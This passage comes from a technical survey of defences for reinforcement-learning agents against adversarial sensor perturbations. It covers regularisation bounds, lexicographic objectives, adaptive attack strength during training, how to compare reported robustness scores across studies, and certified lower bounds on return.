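Researchers had noticed that adding the 2020 penalty to other methods often helped, and Andam and colleagues looked for the reason. One of these methods is Radial, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It works out how far false readings could lower the probability of each good action and raise that of each bad one, and trains the policy to do well even then. Andam and colleagues write $\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ for the policy that the agent in effect follows under the worst disturbance. In the notation used earlier for the noise disadvantage $D(s)$, their bound is

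$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[D(s)] + \frac{2\gamma \max|Q_\pi - V_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{wc}})\big].$$

The first term, which Radial reduces, is the loss from wrong actions in the states that the undisturbed agent visits. The second term accounts for the disturbed agent reaching other states, and the penalty reduces it. This is a good reason to use both Radial and the penalty.

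Andam and colleagues give a similar bound for the worst-case critic, but it explains nothing because it only rearranges the penalty's bound. Its first term equals minus the loss, by an identity like the one that adds up noise disadvantages, so the loss is at most minus itself plus twice the penalty's bound. Their bound on how much the worst-case return can change between training updates is a better argument for combining the critic with the penalty.

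In their experiments, adding the penalty helped in every case. They attacked each agent with 2,328 trained attackers of three kinds, over 1,000 runs per attacker, with these attacked scores:

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial and penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Worst-case critic | −89 | 596 | 185 |
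| Worst-case critic and penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

### Choosing how much reward to give up

With a fixed weight such as $\kappa$, the designer can't tell in advance how much undisturbed reward the agent will lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues put the two aims in order of priority instead, which they call a lexicographic objective. Their algorithm estimates the best undisturbed return $k_1$ and looks for the most robust policy that stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of it:

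$$\max_\theta K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_\theta) \ge k_1 - \epsilon.$$

Ideally, $K_2$ would be the robustness regret with its sign reversed, but the regret depends on the unknown kernel $T$. The method instead uses a stand-in kernel $\hat{T}$, for example uniform noise, and penalises the squared difference between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\hat{T}}$ in each state. If the stand-in connects every state with every other, only constant policies avoid the penalty, and the tolerance keeps the agent from adopting one. During training, a multiplier raises the weight on reward whenever the return falls below the limit.

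In the loop, the agent can earn more with noise by accepting slightly less without it. With equally likely starting states and a sensor that shows each wrong state with probability 0.05, the usual policy earns 94.85, compared with 100 without noise. If the agent instead moves only one time in four when it reads S1, and otherwise stays, it earns 99.03 without noise, which is within a tolerance of 1. With noise it earns 95.88, because a false reading of S1 seldom makes it leave S2 or S3. The regret, which is the reward lost to noise, falls from 5.15 to 3.15.

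Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested agents in three small grid worlds where they must avoid lava or moving obstacles. The agents evidently had to keep about 99% of the best return, since the researchers wanted to deviate from it as little as possible. The paper prints the tolerance as $0.99k_1$, which taken literally would let an agent lose 99% of its return. Each score is the median of ten training runs.

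| Task | Ordinary, no noise | Ordinary, uniform noise | 2020 penalty, uniform noise | Lexicographic, uniform noise | Lexicographic, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

These agents trained with the same uniform noise they later faced, so their scores somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Agents that trained with Gaussian noise instead still scored 0.93, 0.89 and 0.61 under uniform noise, so the benefit carried over to noise with a different distribution. None of the tests used an adversary. Convergence is guaranteed only if the underlying algorithm converges and the agent keeps visiting every state. An agent that can get stuck, as in the loop, doesn't meet the second condition.

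Andam and colleagues also use a multiplier to set the weight during training. The designer chooses the largest acceptable loss as a share of the current return, and the weight rises whenever an estimated bound on the loss exceeds that limit. One of these versions had the highest score under attack on each robot (4,802 on HalfCheetah, 1,487 on Hopper and 4,644 on Walker2d), though not the same one on all three.

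The tolerance a designer chooses is not a guaranteed limit on the loss, because the algorithm leaves out one term of the bound and estimates the constants from samples. The Hopper agent trained with a tolerance of 20% lost 43% of its score under attack, while the HalfCheetah agent with a tolerance of 50% lost only 4%. The tolerance applies to discounted return and the scores are undiscounted, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. The full bound would be far too strict to use in training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and a return of 100, a 20% tolerance would require an average total variation distance below 0.001.

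### How strong should the training attacks be?

If the training attacks are so strong that no response earns any reward, the agent has nothing to learn from. If they are too weak, it learns little about resisting them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the strength to the state. An attack qualifies if an agent that had adapted to it could still achieve at least

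$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{best}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the best value without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best value against the strongest one. If these are 100 and 20, and $\alpha = 0.6$, a qualifying attack must leave at least 68 within reach. The attacks can be strong in open country but have to be weak on a narrow bridge that the agent must cross. In practice, a critic estimates the return for different strengths, with a slowly updated copy of the agent's policy standing in for the fully adapted agent.

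In tests on HalfCheetah, training against attacks of a single fixed strength produced agents that did well only when the test attacks had about the same strength. Training with random strengths gave broader but weaker protection. Training with adaptive attacks at $\alpha = 0.6$ did better, both at every attack strength tested and with no attack. These results come from one robot, with three training runs per setting. The main tests also used the same gradient-based attack as the training, so they don't show how these agents would perform against an adversary that plans ahead.

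All of this training covers only a ball around the true reading, so it offers little protection against the realistic false pictures that Sun and colleagues used, which defeated every defence they tested. Making the policy smoother over a larger region wouldn't solve this, because a car has to treat a crossing with pedestrians differently from an empty one. The car would need independent information, such as readings from a second sensor.

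### What the scores establish

Four studies have tested a PPO agent with the 2020 penalty on Walker2d, always with a radius of 0.05:

| Study | Undisturbed score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 4,487 | 2,908 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | 4,323 | 281 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 6,129 | 401 |

The first two rows appear to describe the same agent (the 2020 row is for the version with convex relaxation). The 2021 study used several old attacks and a new, generally stronger one, yet it missed a weakness that the 2020 study had found. On Hopper, the 2021 attacks were stronger, lowering the score of what seems to be the same penalised agent from 1,224 to 1,076. In the 2025 study, the agent scored 4,101 against a learned adversary trained with PPO but 293 against one trained with SAC, so it would have looked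 almost invulnerable if the researchers had left out the SAC attackers.

Training runs also differ widely, so it matters which agent a study reports. Zhang and colleagues (2021) and Nakanishi and colleagues report the median agent, while Andam and colleagues attacked several agents per method and report the one that held up best.
Those best-agent scores show what a method can achieve when a designer trains many agents and tests them thoroughly, but a designer who trains only one should expect less. Averages can also hide failures. Under one attack, Andam and colleagues' best Walker2d agent averaged 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002, so it probably fell early in some runs.

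Robust training can lower reward when there is no attack, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary SAC agent earned 10,985 without an attack and −51 with one, compared with 6,027 and 4,647 for the best robust SAC agent. The ordinary agent therefore earns more on average unless attackers disturb over 51% of runs at full strength. For the HalfCheetah agents in the 2021 study, the break-even point is only about 15%. Average reward is the wrong criterion if a failure can injure someone.

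### Guaranteeing a minimum return

A policy's score under attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, whereas certificates give lower bounds. Some certificates apply to individual actions. Lütjens and colleagues (2020) compute a guaranteed lower bound on each action's estimated value across all states that could have produced the reading, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. Wu and colleagues (2022) certify how far a reading can shift before the action changes. They also certify a lower bound on total reward.

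Certificates for the total return usually apply to smoothed policies, as described earlier. The designer runs such a policy many times without an adversary, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and subtracts the most that the adversary could change. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* does this with 99% confidence. For $M$ runs with returns between 0 and 100, the first allowance is

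$$100\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2M}},$$

which is 16.3 for 100 runs and 1.6 for 10,000. If the smoothing noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the adversary's total budget is $\epsilon$, the total variation distance is at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a policy averages 95 over 10,000 runs with $\sigma = 0.5$. In this simple version, its certified return is 85 for a budget of 0.1, 55 for 0.5 and 25 for 1. The paper's convex optimisation can give tighter bounds.

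The derivation lets the adversary shift only the first reading. Kumar and colleagues (2021) had justified this for a Euclidean budget by showing that any such adversary reduces to one that uses its whole budget on that reading. But most attacks on simulated robots have a separate limit at each step. For Hopper, with 11 coordinates and a radius of 0.075, an adversary that uses its full allowance for 1,000 steps shifts the readings by a total Euclidean distance of $0.075\sqrt{11{,}000}$, or about 7.9. Keeping the total variation distance at 0.1 against such a budget would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 31 to readings whose normal spread is about 1. No robot could walk with that much noise, so these certificates can't yet confirm the attacked scores in the tables.

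The 2026 paper extends certificates to designers who dislike variable returns. In place of the expected total reward $X$, it certifies

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which is roughly the mean minus $|\beta|/2$ times the variance when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the total is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its mean is 5, but with $\beta = -0.2$ this measure gives 2.8. In two control tasks and a machine-maintenance problem, agents trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certified returns than risk-neutral ones, especially for large budgets. This was true even when the certificate was for the ordinary expected return. In the Lunar Lander task, the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

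The maintenance problem suggests why. The best policy repairs a machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse agent sets that threshold lower. If a worn machine then looks somewhat healthier than it is, the agent is still likely to repair it in time. But an agent that is too risk-averse pays for unnecessary repairs.
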